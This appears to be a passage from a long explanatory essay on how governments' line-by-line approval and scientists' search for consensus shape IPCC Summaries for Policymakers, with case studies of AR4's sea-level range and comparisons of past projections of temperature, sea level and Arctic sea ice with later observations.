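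The sentence on solar and wind is a clearer case of dilution. Denmark wanted the SPM to state that electricity from these sources "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". After Saudi Arabia objected strongly, the authors suggested saying instead that maintaining emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching. Denmark and its allies got some of what they wanted in another paragraph, where the authors added wording on how much solar and wind could contribute to cutting emissions.

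A government that wants to change the authors' draft has to win over those who object, however many others support the change. India asked to delete a sentence on atmospheric carbon dioxide being at its highest for at least two million years, arguing that it gave policymakers nothing to act on. Nineteen governments objected, and the sentence stayed as it was. Fifteen governments backed France's figure on the causes of warming, but three opponents kept it out. The original draft stood both times, so what the authors put in it matters a great deal.

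Delegates also bargained over caveats. When Germany and France wanted the text to describe the limits of removing carbon dioxide from the air, the Saudi delegate warned that her country would then require similar language about the feasibility of solar and other renewables. Brazil objected that a sentence on electric vehicles overlooked countries where biofuels work better. The chair offered to record the objection in the minutes under Principle 10. Brazil thought this was insufficient, and the authors added a sentence on biofuels that governments had already approved for Working Group III.

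Like oil producers and emerging economies, some developed countries had interests to protect. The United States opposed India's request for information on developed countries' emissions and Kenya's request to state that the richest individuals contribute disproportionately. It also joined the Netherlands, Switzerland and Canada in trying to remove a figure from the longer report that showed how much more investment each sector and region needed. The figure stayed, and the United States recorded its opposition.

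### Were any of the changes political?

John Houghton, the former co-chair of Working Group I, wrote in 2007 that "no changes were made" to Summaries for Policymakers "for political or ideological reasons". De Pryck quotes him in *Governmental approval* and contrasts his claim with later work by social scientists. Researchers have documented that Saudi Arabia and the United States repeatedly tried, in the IPCC's early years, to focus attention on the remaining uncertainties to delay action. Others have found that approval can produce generalities that are acceptable to everyone and don't name the actors or sectors responsible. De Pryck, who has observed IPCC sessions since 2014, thinks that most government comments make the text clearer and that some give abstract passages a useful reality check. But delegates behave like negotiators when a statement touches on the UN climate negotiations.

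Robert Stavins, whose passage on international cooperation was shortened in Berlin, wrote more bluntly in a blog post quoted by Pidcock that governments felt free to insist on changes "on purely political, as opposed to scientific bases". Houghton's claim, as he worded it, is hard to defend after Berlin because some delegates openly based their objections on the coming negotiations.

The narrower claim that political pressure has not made SPMs contradict the science holds up much better. The complaints after Berlin concerned missing material, and Stavins did not allege that politics had swayed the main report's conclusions. In Interlaken the authors rejected requests from both directions when they thought the evidence or the context did not support them. They refused Iran's request to add natural causes of warming, because those causes contribute so little, and several delegates' requests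 for more emphasis on the severe effects of temporarily exceeding 1.5°C. When Ecuador queried a "high confidence" label, the chair reminded delegates that the authors were responsible for such labels.

The closest thing to a contradiction is probably the 2007 episode in which delegates lowered the stated certainty of a Working Group II finding. If the chapter kept the higher grade, the summary and the chapter gave different levels of certainty for the same finding. Mach and colleagues did not check SPMs against their chapters, so their data can't show how often this happens. Comparing drafts also misses changes that authors make in anticipation of government objections. According to *Governmental approval*, authors and bureau members consider before a session whether a statement crosses a government's "red line", and this may lead them to censor themselves. Such self-censorship is different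 from the caution that can arise among scientists without government involvement.

The effect also seems to depend on the subject. In both assessments that Mach and colleagues studied, Working Group I's SPM on the physical science lost little text and gained figures. Its most contentious finding in 2013, on cumulative carbon emissions, survived the approval process. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered the IPCC's reports, says that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions. They objected, among other things, that a figure relating carbon dioxide to temperature ignored other greenhouse gases. The references were reportedly the last part of the SPM to be approved. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared their text accordingly. The SPM's findings on cumulative emissions ended up almost twice as long as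 in the draft.

The carbon budget also had obvious consequences for negotiations, so political sensitivity alone cannot explain why the income figures fared worse. A better explanation may be that the relation between cumulative emissions and warming is a physical result, which delegates could criticise for its focus but could not easily replace. Countries can always be grouped in other ways, and each grouping makes different governments look responsible. Still, eight SPMs are a small sample, and the deletions in them follow particular disputes more closely than the division between physical science and mitigation. Working Group III's AR4 summary grew more than any other and had few deletions, while the 2007 summary on impacts had the heaviest deletions.

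### What governments' approval buys

The main argument for line-by-line approval, despite these drawbacks, is that governments can't easily disown a finding they have approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved AR4 and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". *Governmental approval* explains that people involved in the process generally expect governments not to question an approved statement in other international forums, including the UN climate talks. A delegation that has accepted, line by line, that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming will find it hard to argue later that the cause is unknown. Campaigners have used SPMs as evidence in climate lawsuits, where a government presumably finds it awkward to contest text it has approved. The UN's assessments of biodiversity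 and of the global environment have copied the procedure.

Defenders add that the authors keep control of accuracy. They "hold the pen", as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin puts it, and the IPCC would face severe criticism if it altered a statement without their consent. This gives authors leverage if they are willing to use it. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on AR5, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

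The full chapters are the third safeguard. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* notes that deletions from an SPM do not affect the chapters or the longer Technical Summary that the authors also write. This helps less with readers who read only the SPM, so Victor and colleagues have proposed giving the chapters and technical summaries more prominence. Governments have more say over the longer part of a Synthesis Report, which they adopt section by section. In Interlaken, Saudi Arabia asked to delete a sentence from the longer part because delegates had already removed it from the SPM. Switzerland answered that the summary must be grounded in the longer report, which need not mirror it.

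How far approval binds governments is difficult to test. Much of the case that it does rests on the word of people who have led the IPCC, and nobody can observe how governments would have treated the same findings without approving them. The clearest setback came after the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States, which had attached a reservation to its approval, joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia at that year's UN climate conference in opposing a text that would "welcome" the report. All four were concerned that others would use it to call for tougher action. This episode can support either side. The four governments resisted the consequences of an SPM they had approved, but they disputed only a verb in a diplomatic text, which is a much weaker position than disputing the science.

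A delegation's approval also doesn't ensure that politicians at home absorb the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports such a gap in Britain, whose delegates take an active part in approval sessions. Members of Parliament don't attend those sessions, so the result doesn't refute the claim that approval commits governments, but it suggests that the commitment may not reach far beyond the officials who negotiated the text.

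Governments that were absent when the others approved the text have even less ownership of it. The Interlaken session ran 49 hours over schedule. Most delegates from developing countries had left by Saturday night, and by Sunday nobody from Africa was in the room. After Brazil's delegate left that day, nobody from South America was there either. The remaining delegates agreed informally to avoid changing the text unless they had to, because changes would be unfair to those who had gone home.

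## Does seeking agreement among scientists hide the extreme possibilities?

The most disputed figure in AR4, its projection of sea-level rise, owed little to government delegates. Working Group I's SPM projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but the scientists behind that range had decided to leave out a process that could add much more. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and two colleagues used the range in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) to argue that agreement among authors can hide the outcomes governments most need to hear about. Three of the four had worked on AR4.

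### How agreement could narrow a range

Their article appeared in *Science*, and Grist, an environmental news site, excerpted it at length. The argument runs as follows:

1. The general credibility of climate science is no longer in doubt, so governments gain less from another statement of agreement than from a full account of the uncertainty.
2. Authors who aim for consensus concentrate on the outcomes they expect.
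3. Policymakers and scientists then anchor on the published numbers, which means that they start from those numbers and give too little weight to anything outside them.
4. Authors tend to leave out of the numbers whatever they can't model well or can't agree on.
5. The missing processes may be the ones that produce the largest changes, so readers prepare for too narrow a range.

None of this requires anyone to conceal anything. Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledge that the chapters describe the limitations in detail, but complain that in the Summaries for Policymakers the caveats are "often cryptic or lost entirely". Their claim about what authors leave out, however, combines two problems. The search for consensus can explain why a team with conflicting numbers publishes none of them, but not why a team has no usable numbers to begin with.

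Several of their examples concern gaps in models. AR4's warming projections accounted for how a warmer climate affects the amount of carbon held by the land and oceans, but the models used for this left out poorly understood processes, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. Most estimates of the cost of cutting emissions came from models in which technology does not improve in response to policy, which probably makes those estimates too high.

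Their historical parallel is the depletion of the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected depletion from reactions between gases. Most researchers had discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and nearly all models omitted them. In 1985, scientists reported large seasonal losses over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", and the neglected reactions turned out to be the cause. Some scientists had worried about these reactions beforehand, but the assessments of the time played down the uncertainty.

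Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted small groups, or even competing teams, to write shorter reports on particular risks, such as the ice sheets. They thought full assessments might not be needed more than once a decade. In an interview with Peck (2007) for *IEEE Spectrum*, Oppenheimer also recommended expert elicitation, a formal method of collecting probability judgements from individual experts. He said it sometimes gives results quite different from the IPCC's.

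### What the 59 centimetres left out

Stefan Rahmstorf (2007), in *The IPCC sea level numbers*, explains how the authors arrived at their range. Rahmstorf, an oceanographer, was a member of the German delegation at the session that approved the SPM. For the warmest of the six emissions scenarios, the best estimates add up like this:

| Contribution to sea-level rise by 2095 | Centimetres |
|---|---|
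| Expansion of warming seawater | 28 |
| Glaciers and ice caps outside Greenland and Antarctica | 12 |
| Melting minus snowfall on the two big ice sheets | −3 |
| Faster ice flow, held at its 1993–2003 rate | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

The 59 cm figure is the top of the uncertainty range for this scenario, and 18 cm is the bottom of the range for the mildest one.

Ice sheets melt at the surface, but they also flow into the sea, where the ice breaks off. AR4's models could handle surface melting but not sudden changes in flow. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating platform of ice on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf no longer held them back. Because its models could not simulate such events, AR4 assumed that the ice would keep flowing at the 1993–2003 rate until the end of the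 century. Rahmstorf saw no scientific basis for that assumption, since the underlying report described the flow as faster by 2005.

The SPM disclosed the omission. The heading above the numbers reads "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text says the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the contribution from ice flow grew in step with warming. It adds that "larger values cannot be excluded", but that scientists understood too little about ice flow to estimate their likelihood or give an upper bound.

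Many journalists reported that the IPCC had cut its highest projection of sea-level rise from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm in AR4, in 2007, and some put the new figure at 43 cm. But the 88 cm included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, which AR4 discussed only in the text. Without that allowance, the 2001 range went up to 70 cm. Ending the projection in 2095, as AR4 effectively did, lowers this to 65 cm, and also using AR4's narrower confidence interval lowers it to about 62 cm. The top of the range had therefore hardly changed on a like-for-like basis, while scientists had become less certain about the ice. The SPM did say that the 2001 report would have had similar ranges if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way.

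The SPM's table also showed warming of up to 6.4°C beside sea-level figures that covered warming of only up to 5.2°C. Rahmstorf estimated that closing this gap would add roughly 15 cm. Taking everything together, he thought nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre, though he stressed he was not predicting one.

At the approval session in Paris, the German delegation proposed taking the ice-flow estimate out of the table and discussing all changes in ice flow in the text. The numbers would have come down slightly, but readers would have known exactly what they covered. The proposal got no support, and the authors objected, among other things, that they couldn't recalculate the range quickly. The Germans also asked for the SPM to mention that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, but this stayed only in the main report. Pressure from governments is therefore a poor explanation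 for the omission, since at least one government wanted clearer caveats than the authors had written.

### The reply from AR4's authors

The West Antarctic ice sheet was the largest uncertainty. It holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m. In 2001 the IPCC judged it stable for the 21st century and gave a highly uncertain figure for how fast it might disintegrate later. Working Group I's AR4 summary gave no figure for either period. It stated that faster ice flow could make the ice sheets more vulnerable to warming, but that there was "no consensus" on how large the effect would be.

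Solomon, Alley and colleagues answered the criticism in *Science* in January 2008. Susan Solomon had co-chaired Working Group I, and Richard Alley was one of its lead authors. *A closer look at the IPCC report* called several of the critics' statements misleading and disputed the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the group to understate the risk of a large rise. It cited the SPM's verbal statements about the ice sheets as evidence that the group had dealt with the uncertainty.

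Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, argued that a caveat in the text cannot make up for a number in a prominent table, because "numbers are powerful" and readers often ignore the qualifications. They thought it made little sense to highlight projections from ice-sheet models that had failed when compared with observations. They wrote that they were asking the IPCC only to make full use of existing research, including two recent studies that estimated future sea level from past observations, and not to do new research.

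Both sides were partly right. Anyone who read the whole passage would have learned that 59 cm was not an upper limit, but many people did not read it that way. Oppenheimer told Peck that the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg was then citing the range in the United States to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal. This is good evidence about journalists and commentators, but weaker evidence about coastal planners, who have more reason to read the text that accompanies a table.

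The exchange left open whether the search for agreement had caused the omission. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed scientists and analysed IPCC documents to find out. The authors they spoke to agreed that the main cause was new data, which had undermined the earlier view of the ice sheet. The way the IPCC had chosen its writing teams and divided the subject among chapters made the uncertainty harder to handle. Nobody they interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

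Other AR4 teams facing disagreement published wide ranges. One did so for climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from doubling carbon dioxide. Working Group II gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in that range. All these teams worked under the same consensus procedure, so the procedure alone did not force Working Group I to leave the ice out. O'Reilly and colleagues allow that Working Group I may have been right not to impose a consensus that didn't exist, but point out that it could have published the competing numbers to show the disagreement.

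Judith Curry, a climatologist who often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She found no misconduct by the authors, but blamed excessive confidence in 2001 and AR4's failure to explain what had changed since. She too wanted the IPCC to include the full range of plausible scenarios, even rough calculations. AR6 later treated the ice sheets' high-end outcomes separately.

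### Reticence and least drama

Even without pressure to agree, the authors may have leaned toward caution. James Hansen, then at NASA, suggested in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that scientists say less in public about dangers that worry them in private. He had testified in a lawsuit between car manufacturers and California's air regulator that continued growth in emissions would probably raise the sea by more than a metre this century. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with experts.

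Hansen suspected that scientists are rewarded for caution, which he called the "John Mercer effect". In a 1978 paper, the glaciologist John Mercer warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, and Hansen noticed that people treated those who called the paper alarmist as more authoritative. It seemed to him that cautious scientists also got research funding more easily. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his own work. He added that journals more readily accept papers full of caveats.

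These are one man's recollections, and Hansen admitted that he couldn't see how to prove the effect. His own projection helps to explain why other scientists were reluctant to give a number. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the contribution would double every decade. Over nine decades, that adds up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm, or about 5 m. If the contribution doubled every 20 years instead, the total would be about half a metre. Hansen conceded that he could not prove that a ten-year doubling time was right. Alley said that the IPCC's authors had refused to extrapolate because "we don't know enough to give an answer".

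Hansen wrote that "reticence is fine for the IPCC" because its caution makes its conclusions authoritative and widely accepted. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate report on the ice sheets in plain language.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues developed the idea into a general hypothesis, "erring on the side of least drama". They proposed that scientists' regard for restraint, dispassion and scepticism leads them to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Fear of being wrong would not have this effect alone, because it would make scientists as wary of guessing too low as too high. Brysse and her co-authors also doubt that attacks from climate sceptics are a sufficient explanation. Even with no industry or policy at stake, many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the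 dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic.

The hypothesis rests on comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations and on two case histories, one of which concerns ozone. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide, which destroys ozone, over the Arctic. They warned publicly that a major ozone hole might open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which the damaging reactions take place did not form, and no hole opened. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

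This episode shows why a scientist might learn to keep quiet, but it isn't an example of understatement, since the scientists did give the warning. The interviews are more relevant. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, a contributing author to two of those reports, thought each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Both were describing what they believed about their colleagues, and nobody had recorded the private guesses at the time.

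For West Antarctica, Brysse and colleagues describe four ways in which AR4's authors could have handled the ice:

- use the existing ice-sheet models and warn readers about their faults;
- publish several simplified estimates and discuss how credible each one was;
- present the published range as a probable lower bound;
- count only what they could calculate reasonably well and assume that ice flow would stay at its recent rate.

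The AR4 authors chose to hold ice flow constant, which gave a less alarming result than the alternatives. They had considered publishing the simplified estimates but decided against it, partly because that research was new and not yet peer-reviewed. Soon after AR4 came out, some individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres of sea-level rise. Several AR4 authors defended the decision as the best possible judgement given the information they had. Brysse and her colleagues accept that this may be so, but think it equally plausible that the authors were too cautious.

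### The wish to speak with one voice

*Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer, Dale Jamieson and others, examines how scientists reach judgements in assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. Its authors found no fraud or manipulation and little reason to doubt the results overall, but they found a tendency to underestimate how severe threats are and how fast they develop. They summarised the book in *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, an article in Scientific American.

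The book attributes this partly to "univocality", the felt need to speak with a single voice. Many scientists fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, so they look for what everyone can accept. Suppose that most experts put some quantity between 1 and 10, while a few think it could reach 100. All of them accept that it could be between 1 and 10, so the group reports that range and leaves out the 100. In the West Antarctic case, the experts disagreed about whether the ice could disintegrate soon but agreed that it probably would in the long run, and the book argues that the report settled on this common ground.

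That account is hard to reconcile with the 2012 interviews, in which nobody mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, although Oreskes and Oppenheimer worked on both studies. Both could be right if scientists want to present a united front without feeling pressured to. But then the main evidence for that wish, in this case, is the researchers' interpretation of the result. Oppenheimer also co-wrote the 2007 critique, the 2012 interview study, the least-drama paper and the book, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams would be.

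A desire for consensus and a dislike of drama would also have different effects. If a few experts thought a quantity might be far lower than their colleagues did, a group seeking consensus would drop the low values, making its estimate more alarming. A group that disliked drama would have no reason to drop them. Climate risks often have their longest tail on the damaging side, so in most of the cases researchers have studied, both tendencies would make estimates less alarming. A disagreement over unexpectedly mild outcomes would make it easier to tell the two apart.

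### Schmidt's objection

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, doubts that scientists lean toward mild results. In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), he writes that he thinks the ice-sheet and ozone cases reveal a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. Scientists can learn from these cases to attach better caveats to predictions that depend on particular conditions, he writes, but the cases are "weak tea" as evidence of a tendency toward least drama.

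Schmidt also gives counterexamples to the reticence hypothesis. In the 2010s some scientists predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and in 2008 others predicted imminent global cooling. Critics, including Schmidt, objected to these claims because they lacked a physical basis, not because they were dramatic. In 2005 he and his colleagues made a dramatic prediction of Arctic ozone loss, which proved accurate. He complains that the hypothesis is hard to refute because reticent scientists will never admit to being reticent. But Shanklin and Harris did describe such reticence, though mostly in other people.

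In a comment under Schmidt's post, Rahmstorf wrote that scientists who make dramatic predictions are exceptions, and that they risk ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility. He also thought it plausible that writing by consensus pulls an assessment toward the lowest common denominator. Another commenter, Urs Neu, agreed that there might be a bias and gave another reason for it. He wrote that scientists are very cautious about anything they cannot simulate and may therefore neglect it when they discuss worst cases, as earlier IPCC reports had done with unstable ice sheets.

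Schmidt's explanation fits AR4's sea-level range better than the least-drama hypothesis does. The authors included what they could calculate, and Alley said openly that they left out the rest because they didn't know enough. They also put the extra 10 to 20 cm in the text and warned that the rise could be larger, which people wary of alarming results might not have done. Other AR4 teams published wide ranges where they had usable numbers.

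Readers may still get too mild a picture. Counting only what models can handle is neutral in principle, but the part of ice-sheet behaviour that scientists could not model was also the part that could raise the sea by metres. The remedy depends on the explanation. If authors shrink from alarming results, they need to require the same standard of evidence for those as for reassuring ones. If they lack a model, they can ask experts for their judgements. If they are trying to merge several judgements, they can publish them separately instead.

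### Ten experts and one probability

A merged judgement can hide how much experts disagree. In an invented example, ten experts estimate the chance that a disaster will strike a coastal city this century. Eight say 5% and two say 60%.

The median, the middle value when the ten estimates are in order, is 5%, which the IPCC would call "very unlikely". The mean is (8 × 5 + 2 × 60) ÷ 10 = 16%, or "unlikely". Neither figure shows that two of the experts think the disaster is more likely than not.

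Now suppose that the disaster would cost the city £100 million and that a barrier costing £10 million would prevent it entirely.

| What the experts publish | Expected damage without a barrier | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| The median, 5% | £5 million | Does not build |
| The mean, 16% | £16 million | Builds |
| Both figures, with the number of experts behind each | £5 million or £60 million | Considers paying to find out who is right before building |

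If the planner sees only the median, she leaves the city unprotected without knowing that any of the experts thought this was dangerous. The median would still be 5% if the two experts had said 100%, or if four of the ten had said 60%.

The mean does take the minority into account, but it is a probability that none of the ten believes. From the mean alone, the planner can't tell whether all ten experts said 16%. If they had, there would be no rival views for a study to decide between. Here there are two, so a study could be worth a good deal. Suppose it could show which group was right, and the planner gives each expert equal weight, so the majority has an 80% chance of being right. If the majority is right, she doesn't build the barrier and accepts an expected loss of £5 million. If it isn't, she builds for £10 million. Her expected cost is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = £6 million, compared with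 £10 million for building at once, so she could sensibly spend up to £4 million on the study.

If the ten had to agree on a sentence instead, they might settle for "at least 5%", which all of them can accept. The planner would then have a minimum but wouldn't know how far above it the true figure might be, and she could easily mistake the minimum for the estimate. If they wrote only that there was no consensus, she would have no figure.

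If both figures were published, she still could not tell who is right. The two may have noticed a process that the eight have neglected, as a few chemists did before the ozone hole, or they may just be poor judges of probability. She would need their reasons as well as their numbers to decide how seriously to take them.

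## Have the IPCC's projections turned out too low?

If the IPCC's authors lean toward mild estimates, their projections should have turned out too low more often than too high. Some of those projections are now old enough to check. Global temperature has risen about as fast as the IPCC projected. Sea level rose faster than the 2001 and 2007 reports projected, and until about 2012 Arctic sea ice shrank much faster than in the 2007 report's models.

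A projection can turn out too low even if no one was too cautious. The models may have lacked an important process, or people may have emitted more than the scenario assumed. Consensus explains the error only if the IPCC's authors settled on the lowest of several defensible numbers, or if governments weakened what the authors had written.

### Temperature

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global surface temperature with observations made after publication, up to 2017 at the latest. Fourteen projections came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the IPCC's first three assessments. Hausfather and colleagues left the fourth assessment (AR4) out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

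Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. Four showed too much warming and three too little.

A projection can miss because the model has the physics wrong or because its users guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate the two, Hausfather and his co-authors divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. They then scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

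Implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 1.0°C of warming from 2.0 watts per square metre of extra forcing, but the forcing grew by only 1.6 watts and the world warmed by 0.8°C. The projection was 25% too high because it assumed too much forcing. The model still had the physics right, since both the model and the real world warmed by 0.5°C per watt, which implies 1.85°C for the 3.7 watts from a doubling of CO2.

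On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's best-known projection, from 1988, overestimated later warming by about 54% in the scenario he considered most plausible. Much of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. The IPCC's 1990 report assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did. Both projections perform much better after the correction.

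Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author, doubts the least-drama hypothesis, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the result. Some of the early successes were partly luck, because errors offset each other. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them respond too strongly, and ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

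### Sea level

*Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that sea level had risen by 3.2 mm a year since 1993, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate. A temporary surge is unlikely to explain the difference, because AR4 had already reported a similar gap for 1961–2003, for which its models gave 1.2 mm a year and measurements gave 1.8 mm.

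Emissions don't explain the gap either. The carbon dioxide concentration in 2011 was only about 1.5 parts per million above the central projection from 2001. Temperature also followed the central projections closely once the three scientists removed the short-term effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. So the models projected too little sea-level rise from roughly the right amount of warming. Among other things, they assumed that Antarctica would gain enough ice to offset most of Greenland's losses, but both ice sheets were losing mass.

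Rahmstorf had a stake in the result because he had developed a rival method that projects sea level from its past relationship with temperature and gives higher numbers. But the measurements don't depend on his method.

In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues judged an older projection more favourably. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC's 1996 report projected a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9 cm. However, the report underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, its estimates of the other contributions must together have been roughly 1 cm too high.

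| IPCC report | Period | Projected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second assessment, 1996 | About 30 years from the 1990s | Almost 8 cm | 9 cm |
| Third assessment, 2001 | 1993–2011 | 2.0 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year |
| AR5, 2013 | 2007–2018 | 3.8–3.9 mm a year | 3.8–4.0 mm a year |

The verdicts on the 1996 and 2001 reports are compatible. Eight centimetres in 30 years is about 2.7 mm a year, well above the 2.0 mm from the 2001 report. Part of the difference is because the longer period includes later years, when the projected rise is faster. But the IPCC had also lowered its range for the century, from 13–94 cm in 1996 to 9–88 cm in 2001, according to Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018) in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*.

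The AR5 figures come from *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* (Wang, Church and colleagues, 2021), which compared the projections with satellite data after removing natural fluctuations. The match is close, but it covers only 12 years, and AR5 came out about halfway through them. AR5's projections were also higher than AR4's because they included faster changes in the ice sheets.

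A projection can again be right about total sea-level rise but wrong about the ice. *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections* (Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson) summarises a 2020 study in which the two ice sheets added 12.3 mm to sea level between 2007 and 2017, in line with AR5's most pessimistic projections. That is a small part of the rise so far, but ice is the contribution that could grow most. Wang and colleagues caution that their result does not settle how the ice sheets will behave late in the century. Sea-level rise has already sped up. According to RealClimate (2021), a blog written by climate scientists, AR6 gives a rate of 3.7 mm a year for 2006–2018, nearly three times the rate for 1901–1971.

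### Arctic sea ice

The largest mismatch was in the extent of Arctic sea ice in September, at the end of the melting season. *Arctic sea ice decline* (Stroeve, Holland and colleagues, 2007) compared the observed extent with simulations from 13 of the models used in AR4.

| Period | Average decline in the models | Observed decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | 2.5% per decade | 7.8% per decade |
| 1979–2006 | 4.3% per decade | 9.1% per decade |

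No model run showed Arctic sea ice declining as much as it did from 1953 to 2006. The observed decline was about 30 years ahead of the average simulation.

Stroeve and her co-authors considered two explanations. The first was that natural variability added to the loss. Around 1990, unusual winds drove much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice left behind melted more easily. The second was that the models responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. The two models closest to the satellite record had relatively sophisticated treatments of sea ice, which points to a fault in the others. The gap between the models and the observations was also nearly as wide when the comparison stopped in 2001, before several years of exceptional losses.

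The years since then have made natural variability look more important. September ice fell to a record low in 2012, and no September through 2025 was lower. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice had shown no statistically significant decline since 2005, and that climate models produce pauses of this length fairly often. If natural variability can hold the ice nearly steady for two decades, it could also have sped up the earlier loss. A comparison ending in 2012 therefore makes the models look worse than one ending in 2025.

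Stroeve and colleagues took these low numbers directly from the model runs, so whatever the mix of causes, a search for agreement among authors did not produce them.

### The dispute over faster warming

Hansen renewed the charge of understatement in 2025. *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, which he wrote with colleagues, argued that the IPCC had underestimated both climate sensitivity and the cooling effect of aerosols, which are fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. It put climate sensitivity at about 4.5°C, compared with AR6's best estimate of 3°C and likely range of 2.5–4°C.

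Errors in these two quantities can cancel out. A climate with high sensitivity to carbon dioxide and strong aerosol cooling can have the same temperature history as a less sensitive climate with weaker aerosol cooling. The difference appears when the air gets cleaner. In 2020 new rules sharply cut the sulphur in ship fuel, and Hansen and his co-authors think the loss of reflective pollution explains much of the exceptional warmth since 2023. Uncertainty about aerosols also weakens the test of the 17 projections, because the observed forcing depends on estimates of how much aerosols cool the planet.

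Other researchers accept that cleaner air adds to warming, but most estimate a much smaller effect from cleaner ship fuel than Hansen does. Zeke Hausfather told the *Guardian* that Hansen's figures were at the high end of estimates and close to a worst case, but that nobody could confidently call them wrong.

Researchers also disagreed about whether warming had accelerated. Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues found in 2024 that the surface record did not yet show a statistically detectable surge since the 1970s. They calculated that the warming rate would have had to increase by at least 55% for a surge to be detectable. Grant Foster and Rahmstorf later removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, much as they had in 2012, and found a significant acceleration in data up to 2024. Removing this noise makes smaller changes detectable, which partly reconciles the two results.

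The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, the first calendar year above 1.5°C. The following year was slightly cooler but among the three warmest on record. A few hot years can't settle how high climate sensitivity is. Faster warming alone would not prove Hansen right either, because cleaner air would speed up warming even if sensitivity were 3°C. If he is right, the fault lies in how models represent aerosols and clouds, and in how much weight AR6 gave to the evidence for a lower sensitivity.

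### Errors in the other direction

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake was an exaggeration. Working Group II's AR4 report stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Glaciologists knew that so much ice could not melt that quickly. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC expressed regret for the error in January 2010.

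The claim was in a chapter, not the SPM, so delegates never went through it line by line. Reviewers had questioned it, and the authors failed to act on their comments. This was a failure of checking, and one sentence is little evidence of which way the IPCC usually errs, but it does show that an alarming claim could get through author teams and two rounds of review.

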